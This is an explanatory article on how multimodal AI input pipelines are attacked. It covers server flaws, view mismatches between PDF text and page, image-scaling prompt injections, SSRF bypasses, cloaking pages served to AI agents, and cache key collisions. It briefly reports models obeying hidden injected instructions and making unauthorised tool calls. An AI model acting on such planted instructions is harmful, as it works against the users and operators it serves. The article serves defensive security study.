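# Attack surfaces of multimodal input pipelines: files, web addresses, recognised text, image transparency, audio channels and sampled video frames

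## How a file becomes model input

A multimodal AI system accepts documents, images, sound or video as well as typed text. The model computes on numbers and cannot open a file, so other software has to fetch the file, decode it, extract its text, fit the result to the sizes the model accepts and convert it into numbers. Together, this software forms the input pipeline, which takes in a file or web address and outputs numbers. A channel is one route by which content enters the pipeline. A PDF page has at least two channels, the pixels of the page as drawn and the text layer, which is machine-readable text that the file stores separately from how the page looks. Attacks on the pipeline exploit these processing steps, which the person who uploads the file normally cannot watch.

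Much of what is publicly known about these steps comes from vLLM, an open-source serving engine that loads a model onto a server and answers requests from applications. vLLM is built on the machine-learning library PyTorch, whose *vLLM* page says that it runs hundreds of language models and that the University of California, Berkeley contributed it to the Linux Foundation in July 2024. Its code and security advisories are public, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* collects the advisories. One of them describes a flaw that three earlier rounds of fixes had missed. The code for a single model family still fetched any address a user supplied, without the checks that the developers had added elsewhere.

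This record makes vLLM the best-documented case of many faults, but it is little evidence of whether closed systems have fewer, since outsiders cannot inspect them in the same way. Outsiders who test closed systems find problems there too. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested seven commercial services with 25 kinds of PDF whose extracted text differs from the visible page, and every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of them.

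### One upload, step by step

Suppose an insurance clerk receives a surveyor's report on a damaged roof. The report is a short PDF with a photograph of the roof and a link to a video of the inspection. The clerk uploads it to an AI assistant and asks what the repair should cost.

The pipeline first gets the file's bytes. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, an application can include them in the request, point to a file it uploaded earlier, or give a web address from which a server fetches the document. This step doesn't change the content, but a file that is too large can be rejected. OpenAI's *File inputs* guide requires each file to be under 50 MB, and vLLM's *Security* guide gives a default limit of 256 MB for remote files. If the server fetches any address it receives, an attacker can make it send requests inside its own network, which is called server-side request forgery. The PDF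 contains only a link to the video, so the footage enters the pipeline only if the application submits that address as a video or the model has a tool that opens it.

Next the software identifies the file type, which determines how much of the report reaches the model. OpenAI sends a vision-capable model both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word document. If the surveyor had sent a Word file, the model would not have received the photograph. From a spreadsheet, the model gets at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, with a machine-written summary. The same file can also be processed differently within one product. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a PDF that a user attaches to a prompt keeps its pictures, while only the text is extracted from a PDF among a project's stored files.

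A program called a decoder then turns the file's bytes into pixels, sound samples or text. The photograph may occupy 4 MB compressed, but at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and three bytes per pixel it expands to 36 MB. An attacker can make a file declare far larger dimensions, so vLLM rejects any image above about 179 million pixels before allocating memory for it.

The pipeline can take text from the text layer or read it from pixels with optical character recognition (OCR). Text extraction keeps the words but loses their typeface, colour and often their arrangement on the page. Anthropic converts every page into an image and supplies the extracted text beside it, so the model receives each page as both image and text. The roof photograph reaches the model as part of a page image, at whatever size it had on the page.

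Preprocessing changes decoded input to fit the model. Large images are scaled down. Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude* gives a limit of 2,576 pixels on the long edge for Claude 4.7 and later models, so the roof photograph, sent as a separate file, would arrive with at most 41% of its pixels. By default, the engine described in vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* guide replaces transparent areas with white, and for models that expect a single audio channel it averages the channels of a stereo recording into one. Video loses the most data. A sample program in the same guide passes a model four frames of a clip as still pictures. For ten seconds of the inspection video at 30 frames a second, it would drop 296 of the 300 frames and all of the surveyor's spoken commentary.

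To avoid repeating this work, servers cache results under an identifier for each item. vLLM normally computes the identifier from the content, but it also lets an application supply its own identifier and then skip sending the picture. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its Dynamo serving software has a front end that by default derives the identifier from the full web address, so the identifier stays the same even if the picture at that address changes.

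The remaining input is then encoded. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the process as three functions. An encoder for each type of input turns it into vectors, Z_i = E_i(X_i). A fusion step combines them, Z = f(Z_1, …, Z_n), and an output stage produces the answer, Y = g(Z). Input size is measured in tokens, each a word fragment or a small square of an image. Stream reports that Claude uses one token per 28-by-28-pixel patch, so a picture of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens. Models accept a limited number of tokens, which long documents can exceed. In ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI gives the model the first 110,000 tokens of a single long document and leaves the rest in a search index, where a later query may not find it.

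Finally, the model may call tools, such as a search, a browser or a program that runs code. A tool can work from a different version of the file than the model has. For example, ChatGPT Enterprise passes a spreadsheet to Python code instead of giving the model its text. Tools also let the model act on a misreading. vLLM can connect to a demonstration code interpreter that runs model-written code in a container. vLLM's developers warn that this container has no network isolation by default.

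### The human view and the model view

The human view is what a person sees or hears when opening the input. The model view is what the pipeline passes to the model. A view mismatch is any difference between the two for the same input, and either view can contain something the other lacks. *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (2026), a study of headsets that use cameras to show wearers their surroundings, has examples of both cases. In one, the captured frame included a stop sign outside the wearer's view. GPT-5.4, asked for the most safety-related object in the scene, named the sign instead of the knife in front of the wearer. In another, the captured frame lacked something the wearer could see.

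Some mismatch between the human view and the model view is unavoidable, since even shrinking a photograph changes it, but only material differences matter. Liu and Ming define two integrity conditions for PDFs that also apply to other inputs. Soundness means the model view adds nothing material to the human view and contradicts nothing in it. Completeness means the model view leaves out nothing material. They count a claim as material if its presence, absence or contradiction would change the result of the task. If the surveyor's page shows a repair cost of 4,000 and the extracted text has 40,000 instead, both conditions fail for the clerk's question.

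Whether lost detail matters therefore depends on the question. Losing fine detail in the roof photograph doesn't affect the answer when the clerk asks who wrote the report, but it prevents a reliable answer about whether a particular tile is cracked. A pipeline that fixes the image size before it receives the question cannot guarantee that the image will keep the detail needed for every question.

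### Four outcomes

Some attacks compromise or crash the server without involving the model, so better judgement by the model can't prevent them. GitHub's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), an advisory from February 2026, describes two vLLM flaws that together let an attacker run commands on the server by submitting the address of a malicious video. According to GitHub's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026), a crafted one-pixel image could crash an engine serving Idefics3-type models. Typed text can also cause a crash. Red Hat (2026) recorded that vLLM before version 0.20.0 mistook text spelling out an image placeholder for a real one, then failed when it looked for the missing image.

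In other attacks, the server works normally but hostile content reaches the model. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, covered images containing an instruction that becomes visible only when a platform shrinks them. The instruction triggered unauthorised tool calls in Google Gemini and three other products.

Real content can also arrive distorted. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) lists a vLLM fault from June 2026 that caused the software to ignore the orientation recorded in a photograph, so the model could receive a picture sideways that every image viewer displays upright. The same versions mishandled one kind of PNG transparency and made faint overlays visible.

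Some content never reaches the model. According to the same advisory, the image library loaded only the first frame of an animation. Often content is lost without any mistake or attack. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, forwards at most eight images per PDF when it uses one OCR engine, because some providers reject more. An attacker who knows this limit can still use it to keep a picture from the model by placing it ninth.

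Improving the model cannot restore information that the pipeline has discarded. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that call for opposite answers but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. Suppose a statement is true of the first image in a pair and false of the second. The model receives the same input for both, so it accepts the statement with the same probability p each time. It is therefore correct with probability p on the first image and 1 − p on the second, and its average accuracy is ½(p + (1 − p)) = ½ for any value of p.

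### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is content in the material being processed that the model treats as instructions. The instructions can be in text, an image or a recording. For example, a line in the surveyor's report might tell the assistant to recommend full payment. The clerk's question and the surveyor's words are in the same input, and the model has to infer which has authority. Jain and colleagues trace the weakness to the ability to follow instructions, which also makes these models useful.

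An instruction that reaches a model does not necessarily control it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other tests give quite different rates. The average in *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, is 19.6%. No model in that benchmark openly refused more than 1.0% of the time, so most of the failed injections failed for other reasons.

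How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model, and also on the software around it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) compared five models on injections in technical documents and found mean attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 3.7% for Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent without Anthropic's product safeguards, and no successes in 129 scenarios with them.

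Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic figures that put the chance of a successful injection against Opus 5 at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's low rates may not hold against attackers who adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that highly capable models are unusually good at working together to write new injections.

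Resistance to instructions also doesn't protect a model against false facts, such as a wrong repair cost, because they contain no command to refuse. Liu and Ming planted claims and answers, but no commands, in PDFs whose visible pages did not contain them. The models usually treated the planted text as ordinary evidence.

### Who the attacker may be

The uploader has the most control, choosing every byte of the file, the web address, the question and, on some servers, the cache identifier. An uploader has little to gain from deceiving an assistant that answers only them, so the likely targets are the server, its other users, and any filter or automated decision that depends on the file.

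Liu and Ming assume that the attacker is the author of a third-party document, who controls only the PDF and has no access to the user's question, the model or the preprocessing software. The attacker has to guess what the user will ask, which is not hard with an invoice or a repair estimate. The victim is the user, who uploads the file in good faith.

The owner of a web page controls what a server receives when it requests the page's address. The server may get a redirect to another address, an enormous file or a very slow reply. The owner can also change the content between requests, so a clerk who watches an inspection video in the morning and a pipeline that fetches it in the afternoon may get different videos.

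## File bytes and the programs that decode them

Software works out a file's type mostly from evidence that the sender supplies: the ending of the file's name, the type declared in the request (such as image/png) and the opening bytes. Many formats start with a fixed signature. Every PNG image begins with the same eight bytes, and a PDF normally begins with the characters %PDF. The name and the declared type are only labels, and a sender can put one format's label on a file of another format. The service documented in DeepSeek's *Vision* accepts four image formats and identifies them from the file's content, ignoring both labels.

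A file's signature doesn't always identify its format. A Word document is a ZIP archive with particular files inside, so it starts with the same bytes as any other ZIP, and a program has to read further to recognise it. HEIC photographs, AVIF images and MP4 videos share one container format, and near the start they differ only in a short code.

Two programs can therefore identify the same file as different types. Suppose the clerk's assistant has a scanner that identifies file types by name and an extractor that identifies them by their opening bytes, and someone sends a PDF named roof.jpg. The scanner applies its rules for pictures, which don't include searching a text layer. The extractor treats the file as a PDF and passes its text to the model.

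A file can also be valid in two formats at once, so two programs can read it differently and both be correct. Security researchers call such a file a polyglot. Polyglots are possible because programs start reading different formats in different places. A JPEG decoder starts at the first byte and stops at a marker for the end of the picture, while a ZIP reader looks for the archive's table of contents at the end of the file. If a 5 MB file has a photograph in its first 4 MB and an archive in its last 1 MB, an image viewer shows the photograph and an archive tool lists the files in the archive. A scanner that opens the file as a photograph checks only the picture and approves it. If a later program opens the same file as an archive, it gives the model documents that the scanner never examined.

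Checking the opening bytes doesn't help here, since the file really is a JPEG. A pipeline is safer if it decides the type once, passes that decision to every later program and tells each decoder which format to read, so that no program detects the type again. It can also reject pictures with data after the end marker, but this also rejects some legitimate uploads, because certain phones store a short video clip there.

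Sometimes the checking program cannot read a file's format. Discourse, the software behind many web forums, checked most uploaded images with a program called FastImage. FastImage did not support HEIC, the format in which iPhones usually save photographs, so Discourse sent those files to ImageMagick, a conversion program that opens them with the libheif library. The security company Hacktron reports in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) that it used this route in July 2026 to run its own code on OpenAI's help forum.

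Even a correctly identified file has a name that the sender chose. Drupal's *Ffmpeg Image Toolkit* (2026), an October advisory, describes a website add-on that passed file names to the media program FFmpeg without properly cleaning them. Anyone who could upload images to the site could potentially run code on the server. The fault was in the add-on, so updating FFmpeg would not have fixed it.

### Why decoders are exposed

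A decoder uses numbers in the file to calculate how much memory it needs and where each part of the picture goes, and an attacker can choose those numbers. Many decoders are written in C or C++, which don't automatically check whether a write stays inside the memory reserved for it, so a wrong calculation can make the decoder overwrite neighbouring data, including data that determines which code runs next. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the same mistake would normally stop the program with an error.

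Decoders are also large. Clubic's *Le logiciel invisible derrière YouTube, VLC, Netflix et vos serveurs médias* puts FFmpeg at 1.5 million lines of C, which volunteers maintain almost alone. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. Clubic adds that in June the startup Depthfirst found 21 more flaws for about $1,000 of computing, some in code that was 15 to 23 years old. Because the code is public, attackers can search it for about the same price.

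Rarely used formats add to the exposure. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a video-editing format. The code that reserved memory for a frame's colour data and the code that filled it rounded the number of rows differently, so the decoder could write one row too many. Every standard FFmpeg package that JFrog tested had this decoder switched on. JFrog lists vLLM among the projects that inherited the flaw, but not among the programs in which it confirmed a crash.

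JFrog then used a 50 KB video to run commands on a media server. SC Media's *FFmpeg vulnerability ‘PixelSmash’ could enable RCE via video file* reports that the attack worked only with address space layout randomisation (ASLR) switched off. ASLR places a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, and Linux has it on by default. JFrog had therefore demonstrated only a crash against an ordinary server, and would have needed another flaw to learn the addresses and run commands. FFmpeg 8.1.2, released in June, fixes the MagicYUV flaw.

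A filter that examines extracted text or decoded pixels also runs only after the decoder has finished, so it gives no more protection during decoding than the model does.

### CVE-2026-22778: an error message and a video link

An attacker could get those addresses from a vLLM error message. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-22778, became public on 2 February 2026. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library PIL produced an error that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the error to the sender. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, estimates that this cut the number of guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about 8. Since 4 billion is roughly 2³² and 8 is 2³, the message revealed about 29 of the 32 unknown bits.

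To take control of the server, the attack also needed a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also store video frames. A malformed file could make the decoder write past the end of its memory. vLLM opened videos with OpenCV, which relies on FFmpeg, so an attacker could deliver the file by sending a request with a link to a malicious video. Combining this memory error with the leaked address let an attacker run commands on the server.

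GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Only servers running a video model were exposed. An attacker needed no account on them, because vLLM has no authentication by default. Requiring a key didn't prevent the attack, since one route into the software processed the request before checking the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw Critical, the company's highest level, and lists no workaround that meets the company's standards for ease of use and stability.

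Version 0.14.1 contains the fix, which Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* describes as cleaning the error responses from image processing. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) made the JPEG2000 flaw public on 9 September 2025, nearly five months before the vLLM advisory, and lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. Months later, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) still listed Ubuntu 26.04 as vulnerable. Ubuntu's maintainers had declined to adapt the fix for three older releases because it would have required too many changes.

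Cleaning the error messages removes one source of leaked memory addresses, but any old copy of FFmpeg still has the memory error. An administrator who updates vLLM therefore also needs to know which copy of FFmpeg it loads, since that copy may not be the operating system's own. Clubic warns that forgotten copies inside container images and Python packages are often the most exposed.

### Small files that fill a server's memory

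An attacker can stop a server without exploiting a memory error by sending a decompression bomb, a small file that takes up far more memory once decoded. An RGB image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels has 400 million pixels and, at three bytes each, decodes to 1.2 GB. If every pixel is the same colour, PNG can compress the image about a thousandfold, to little more than 1 MB. Ten copies in one request would pass a 50 MB upload limit and then need 12 GB of memory.

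vLLM's pixel limit stops this image, because the software can read the dimensions from the start of the file without decoding the rest. The largest image that the limit permits, at about 179 million pixels, still takes up 537 MB.

Compressed audio expands in the same way when decoded. vLLM's transcription service limited the size of the compressed upload but not of the decoded recording. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) reports that, as a result, a 25 MB Opus file grew to about 14.9 GB, roughly 600 times its original size. At 48,000 samples a second and four bytes per sample, that is more than 21 hours of single-channel audio. OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity of 6.5 and lists 0.23.1rc0 as the first fixed version.

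A limit can also fail to cover every request. By default, vLLM takes at most 32 frames from a video, and the code that opens ordinary video files enforced this limit. vLLM also accepts a video as a series of JPEG images encoded as text inside the request, but the code for that form did not check the number of frames. One decoded frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs 6.2 MB of memory, so 32 frames need 199 MB and 5,000 need 31 GB. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026) describes a single request with thousands of frames exhausting the server's memory and crashing it. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.7.0 until version 0.19.0 fixed it.

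OSV's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) describes the same flaw, with the same affected function and fixed version, so a count of vLLM's vulnerabilities should include it only once. The entry with the earlier number is scored as if the attacker needs an account, which gives a severity of 6.5, and the later one is scored as if no account is needed, which gives 7.5. A default installation has no authentication, so 7.5 is the better figure for it.

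In October 2026, Ferris (2026) reported in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that the code for Nemotron-VL models changed the image library's pixel limit at startup. That setting applies to the whole running program, so the change removed a limit that other components depended on, and crafted images could then use unlimited memory. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, has a severity of 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x. Ferris presents the patch as new that week, but vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was already out in late August, so an up-to-date server had the fix about two months before the report.

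### Repairs and their limits

The evidence on defences comes from advisories and incidents rather than controlled tests, so it shows how some fixes have failed but not how often fixes work.

Updating is the obvious fix, but the break-in at OpenAI's forum shows how updates can arrive late. The libheif developers had changed the faulty code the year before. Hacktron says they did not mark the change as a security fix and it received no CVE number. That may explain why Debian, the Linux distribution on which Discourse built its software, had not adopted it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, instead identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, published in May 2026 with a severity of 7.1. On either account, Debian was still distributing vulnerable versions in July. It released its update for Debian 13 on 8 August, two weeks after the break-in.

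The forum's upload feature was not a model's input pipeline, but much other software includes the same library. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists Slack, Meta's products, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js among the targets the team found it could attack through HEIF or AVIF images. The project took three researchers two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage. Adapting the attack to another company usually took a day or two, so an operator who waits for a distribution's routine update can be weeks late.

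Limits checked before decoding stop most decompression bombs with little computation, but they have to cover totals as well as single items. Cloudflare's *Limits and formats* sets a limit of 100 million pixels for an image-processing service and counts every frame of an animation towards it, so ten frames of 500 by 500 pixels use 2.5 million. Very small inputs need checking too. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026), the one-pixel image crashed Idefics3 servers because its dimensions were ambiguous and the software built arrays whose shapes did not match. A file can also contain more data than its header declares, so the decoder has to keep counting while it writes. No size limit would have caught JFrog's 50 KB video.

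A pipeline can run each decoder in a separate process with a cap on memory and time, no network access and no passwords or keys. The memory cap then applies whichever code path decodes the file, and a crash ends one request instead of the whole service. Discourse began isolating ImageMagick this way within days of Hacktron's report. The isolation can itself have flaws. Hacktron found that when its code ran inside a restricted environment, AI models helped the team get past the restrictions. A process that handles many people's files also has many people's data in its memory, so Hacktron recommends an environment that the operator discards after use.

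Isolation doesn't make the decoder's output trustworthy either, because an attacker who controls the isolated process can still choose the pixels or text it returns to the pipeline. Monitoring for crashes would help but seems to be rare. Hacktron sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed companies' image processors, and knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed.

Accepting fewer formats reduces the amount of code an attacker can reach. An operator can build FFmpeg without the MagicYUV decoder, and few users would miss it. Refusing HEIC would cause more trouble for people who photograph damage with an iPhone, and hardly any video service could refuse H.264, the format whose decoder contained the sixteen-year-old flaw Mythos found. The restriction also has to apply to the decoders. Rejecting JPEG2000 images at the upload form would not have prevented the vLLM attack, because the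 JPEG2000 data arrived inside a video.

Generic error messages would have hidden the memory address that vLLM leaked, and they have little downside if the full error goes to a private log. But other output can leak the same information. In *WordPress libheif RCE*, Tiron (2026) recovered memory addresses from the pixels of a converted image that a WordPress site returned, and rewording the site's errors would not have prevented that. An assistant that answers only in text returns much less of the decoded data, but one that shows thumbnails or edits pictures returns pixels, as the WordPress site did.

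Re-encoding means decoding a file and writing a new one from the pixels or sound samples alone. If a file is both a photograph and an archive, re-encoding removes the archive, and every later program receives a format that the pipeline chose. It does not remove instructions visible in the picture. It also requires a decoder to open the hostile file first, and Hacktron attacked the HEIC conversion step on OpenAI's forum. Re-encoding protects the programs that come after it, but the conversion itself needs to run in an isolated process.

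## Web addresses, redirects and caches

When a pipeline receives a web address instead of a file, most attacks on the fetch succeed because the software approves one host and connects to another, or approves a page and later reads a changed version. Caches have a related weakness because they find stored results by a short key, and a badly made key can return a result that came from a different input.

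### From an address to a file

Suppose the clerk's assistant is allowed to load videos only from the surveyor's website, and the clerk submits the link to the roof inspection. The software first parses the address, splitting it into a scheme (usually https), an optional user name, a host, an optional port number and a path. It compares the host with a list of approved ones. Next it looks up the host's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), connects to it and requests the file. The server can send the file or a redirect, which is an instruction to request a different web address. When the file arrives, the software stores it.

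The pipeline checks the host early, and each later step can make that check worthless. Two programs may parse the same web address differently, so that one checks the approved host while the other connects elsewhere. The owner of a domain controls which IP address DNS returns and can change it between two lookups. A redirect replaces the approved web address with an unchecked one. A cached file may also differ from what the web address returns a week later.

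GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) describes a DNS rebinding flaw in langchain-openai, a package that connects applications to OpenAI's models. To estimate how many tokens an image would use, the package looked up the host's IP address, checked that it was public, and then looked it up again to fetch the image. An attacker who controlled the domain could return a public address the first time and an internal one the second. The package only measured the image's width and height and never returned its content, so an attacker could at most infer from delays or errors whether a service existed at an internal address. GitLab rates the flaw's severity 3.1 out of 10, and version 1.1.14 fixes it.

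### Server-side request forgery

A company's firewall usually keeps outsiders away from its databases and control panels but lets its own servers reach them. Many of these internal services require no password because their operators assume only trusted machines can connect. In server-side request forgery, an outsider reaches these services by giving the model server an internal address to fetch.

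On cloud-hosted machines, attackers can also target the metadata service, which the large cloud providers run at a fixed address that only the rented machine can reach. Programs on the machine use it to get temporary credentials for other parts of the customer's account, such as file storage. In *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an account of a real attack, the security company Sysdig warns that machines running vision models typically have broad permissions, so one set of stolen credentials can compromise the whole account.

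Running a model across several servers creates more internal services to attack. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) gives the example of llm-d, which coordinates many vLLM servers. An attacker could make one vLLM server send a false report about how full its cache is, and llm-d might then add or remove servers wrongly. vLLM fetches media with a GET request, the kind a browser uses to open a page, so this attack works only if the internal service changes something in response to a GET.

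### vLLM's list of allowed domains

The same advisory covers CVE-2025-6242, the first in a series of such flaws in vLLM. The code that loaded media from web addresses accepted any host, including internal ones. It confined local files to a folder that the administrator chose, but this limit did not apply to network requests. The flaw affected versions 0.5.0 to 0.10.2 and has a severity score of 7.1. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6242 vllm* (2025), the company logged the flaw on 18 June 2025, almost 16 weeks before it became public on 7 October.

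Version 0.11.0 let administrators list the domains from which vLLM may load media. Updating the software is not enough, because someone must also fill in the list. vLLM's security guide also warns that redirects can bypass the list and recommends turning them off with a separate setting. Many large websites have pages that forward visitors to whatever address the link contains, for instance to count clicks. If an approved site has such a page, an attacker can submit a link to it that redirects vLLM to an address inside the company's network.

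In January 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) reported a way around the list that needed no redirect. vLLM parsed each address twice. According to OSV, the check used a function from Python's standard library, while the package that made the request used its own parser. The two parsers interpreted backslashes differently, as libraries often do, because browsers treat a backslash in a web address as a forward slash but the older internet standard doesn't permit one there. An attacker could write an address in which the check found an approved host and the request went to an internal one. This flaw also has a severity of 7.1.

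The developers then made the check use the same parser as the request, but vLLM's second fetching function, used for concurrent downloads, relied on a third parser. Corgea's *vLLM has SSRF Protection Bypass* explains that the new check treated everything after the backslash as part of the path. The third parser treated the approved host as a user name, so the function connected to the host written after it. The flaw is CVE-2026-25960, with a severity score of 5.4.

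NixOS's *SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* lists 0.17.0 as the version that closes this gap. It lists 0.15.1 as the version with the January fix, whereas GitLab lists 0.14.1, the release that also stopped the video attack CVE-2026-22778. Either way, administrators need at least 0.17.0 to get both SSRF fixes. These fixes covered only the shared loading code and missed the model family that had its own.

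### An attack through an image loader

In April 2026, Sysdig recorded attackers using this kind of flaw against LMDeploy, a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory whose image loader fetched any web address without checking it. Sysdig put a vulnerable server online as a decoy, and the first attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub added the flaw to its main advisory database on 21 April. Nobody had published attack code, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check. LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory on their project page three days before GitHub's listing, so an attacker who watched that page would have had about three and a half days to prepare.

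The attacker used the image loader to map the internal network, sending ten requests in eight minutes. One gave the address of the cloud metadata service as the location of an "image", and others pointed to the ports that the databases Redis and MySQL normally use. Another pointed to an outside service that records who contacts it, which would have confirmed that the server could reach the internet.

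This was one visitor to one decoy, so it doesn't show how many real servers attackers have reached. Stealing the credentials would also have been harder than requesting them. Sysdig writes that LMDeploy passed whatever it fetched to the model, but credentials are text, which an image decoder would normally reject. The attacker could read them only if the server repeated that text somewhere, such as in an error message. Mapping the network is easier, because an attacker can usually tell a closed port from an unreadable reply by the error or the delay.

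### Pages that change after the check

A request to the right host can still return the wrong content, because the site's owner can replace a picture after a moderator has approved it.

Agents that operate a web browser face the same problem within a single action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied what happens when a page changes while the model is deciding what to do, which can take several seconds. They call an agent vulnerable when two conditions hold:

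s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the page when the agent looks at it, s_u is the page when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action a refers to on page s. A rotating advertisement in a corner meets only the first condition. Suppose the clerk tells an agent to order roof tiles if they cost less than 500. The agent sees a price of 480, but the price rises to 560 while the agent is deciding. The order button hasn't moved, but pressing it would break the clerk's instruction.

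Ordinary websites can cause such errors without any attacker. On the Forbes home page, the researchers found that a late-loading advertisement could cover the spot an agent was about to click. They tested ten popular open-source agents and found the weakness widespread. Their fix records changes to the page while the model is deciding and checks the record immediately before the action. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the exposed period from seconds to on the order of a tenth of a second. The fix detects only changes that reach the browser, so it would miss a price increase on the shop's server if the page had not refreshed.

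### Pages made for agents

A website can also give two visitors different content at the same moment. This practice, called cloaking, began as a way to show search engines a more favourable page than people saw. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists three ways a site can decide who gets which page: reading the user agent, a line in which the visiting program identifies itself; looking up the visitor's network address; or testing whether the visitor runs the page's scripts.

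In October 2025 the security company SPLX built sites that served one page to ordinary browsers and another to OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT and Perplexity. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes the method as reliable, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it needed only a trivial user-agent check. Because SPLX used its own sites, the test shows that the method works but not how many people use it.

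A website may still be able to recognise an AI agent that hides its identity. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI web agents to their own test sites between January and May 2026. They compared details of each visitor's connection, request and browser, such as the encryption methods that the visitor's software offered. These details distinguished all six agents from people and from one another, and trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to identify. The human visits came from the researchers' own machines, so a site with more varied visitors would probably mistake some people for agents.

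*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that visitor-specific content reaches chatbot users. The researchers set up 20 websites about people and companies, each with ten facts that changed with each visitor. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles, so a chatbot's answer revealed which visitor's copy it had used. Each site had an average of 592 distinct visitors. The researchers questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026, and 18 repeated facts from the sites.

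Ten of those 18 repeated facts that the sites had given only to a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index. Claude, for example, returned the copy made for Brave's search engine. A site owner can therefore mislead a chatbot's users by giving the search engine a false page, without having to recognise the chatbot. Six of the 18 used copies given to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, which a site that relies on the user agent would not single out. In either case, a person who opens the link to check the answer may see a third version, so the view mismatch exists before any decoder runs.

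Some differences between what agents and people encounter on a website are not malicious. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a November comparison of agents, conventional crawlers and people, found that agents encountered tracking activity that was absent from the human visits. However, that result concerns tracking code and provides little evidence about the text on the pages.

No one yet knows how often websites deceive agents this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,300 prompt injections in a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one for every 78,000. Most of them were hidden from human readers, and a small set of reusable templates accounted for 95%. But a survey receives only the pages that servers send it, so it would miss instructions that a site shows only to visitors it identifies as agents.

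### How a cache confuses two images

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, write the calculation of a cache key as

k = H(S(d, m), id)

The data d might be an image's pixels, and the metadata m its width, height and colour format. S combines them into one sequence of bytes. H is a hash function, which turns a sequence of any length into a short value. The value id identifies the customer. If two different images get the same key k, the server reuses the first image's result for the second, so the model never receives the second image.

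vLLM's calculation left out the metadata. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) gives the example of a 30-by-100 image and a 100-by-30 image. Each has 3,000 pixels, or 9,000 bytes at three bytes per pixel. Memory holds the pixels row by row without marking where a row ends, so the same bytes can describe either shape. With six pixels, the sequence A B C D E F could be an image of two rows or one of three:

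| Two rows of three | Three rows of two |
|---|---|
| A B C | A B |
| D E F | C D |
| | E F |

Two different images can contain the same sequence of pixels if their row lengths differ. vLLM hashed only the sequence, so it gave both images the same cache key. Usually only one of the two is recognisable, because the wrong row length breaks a photograph into slanted stripes.

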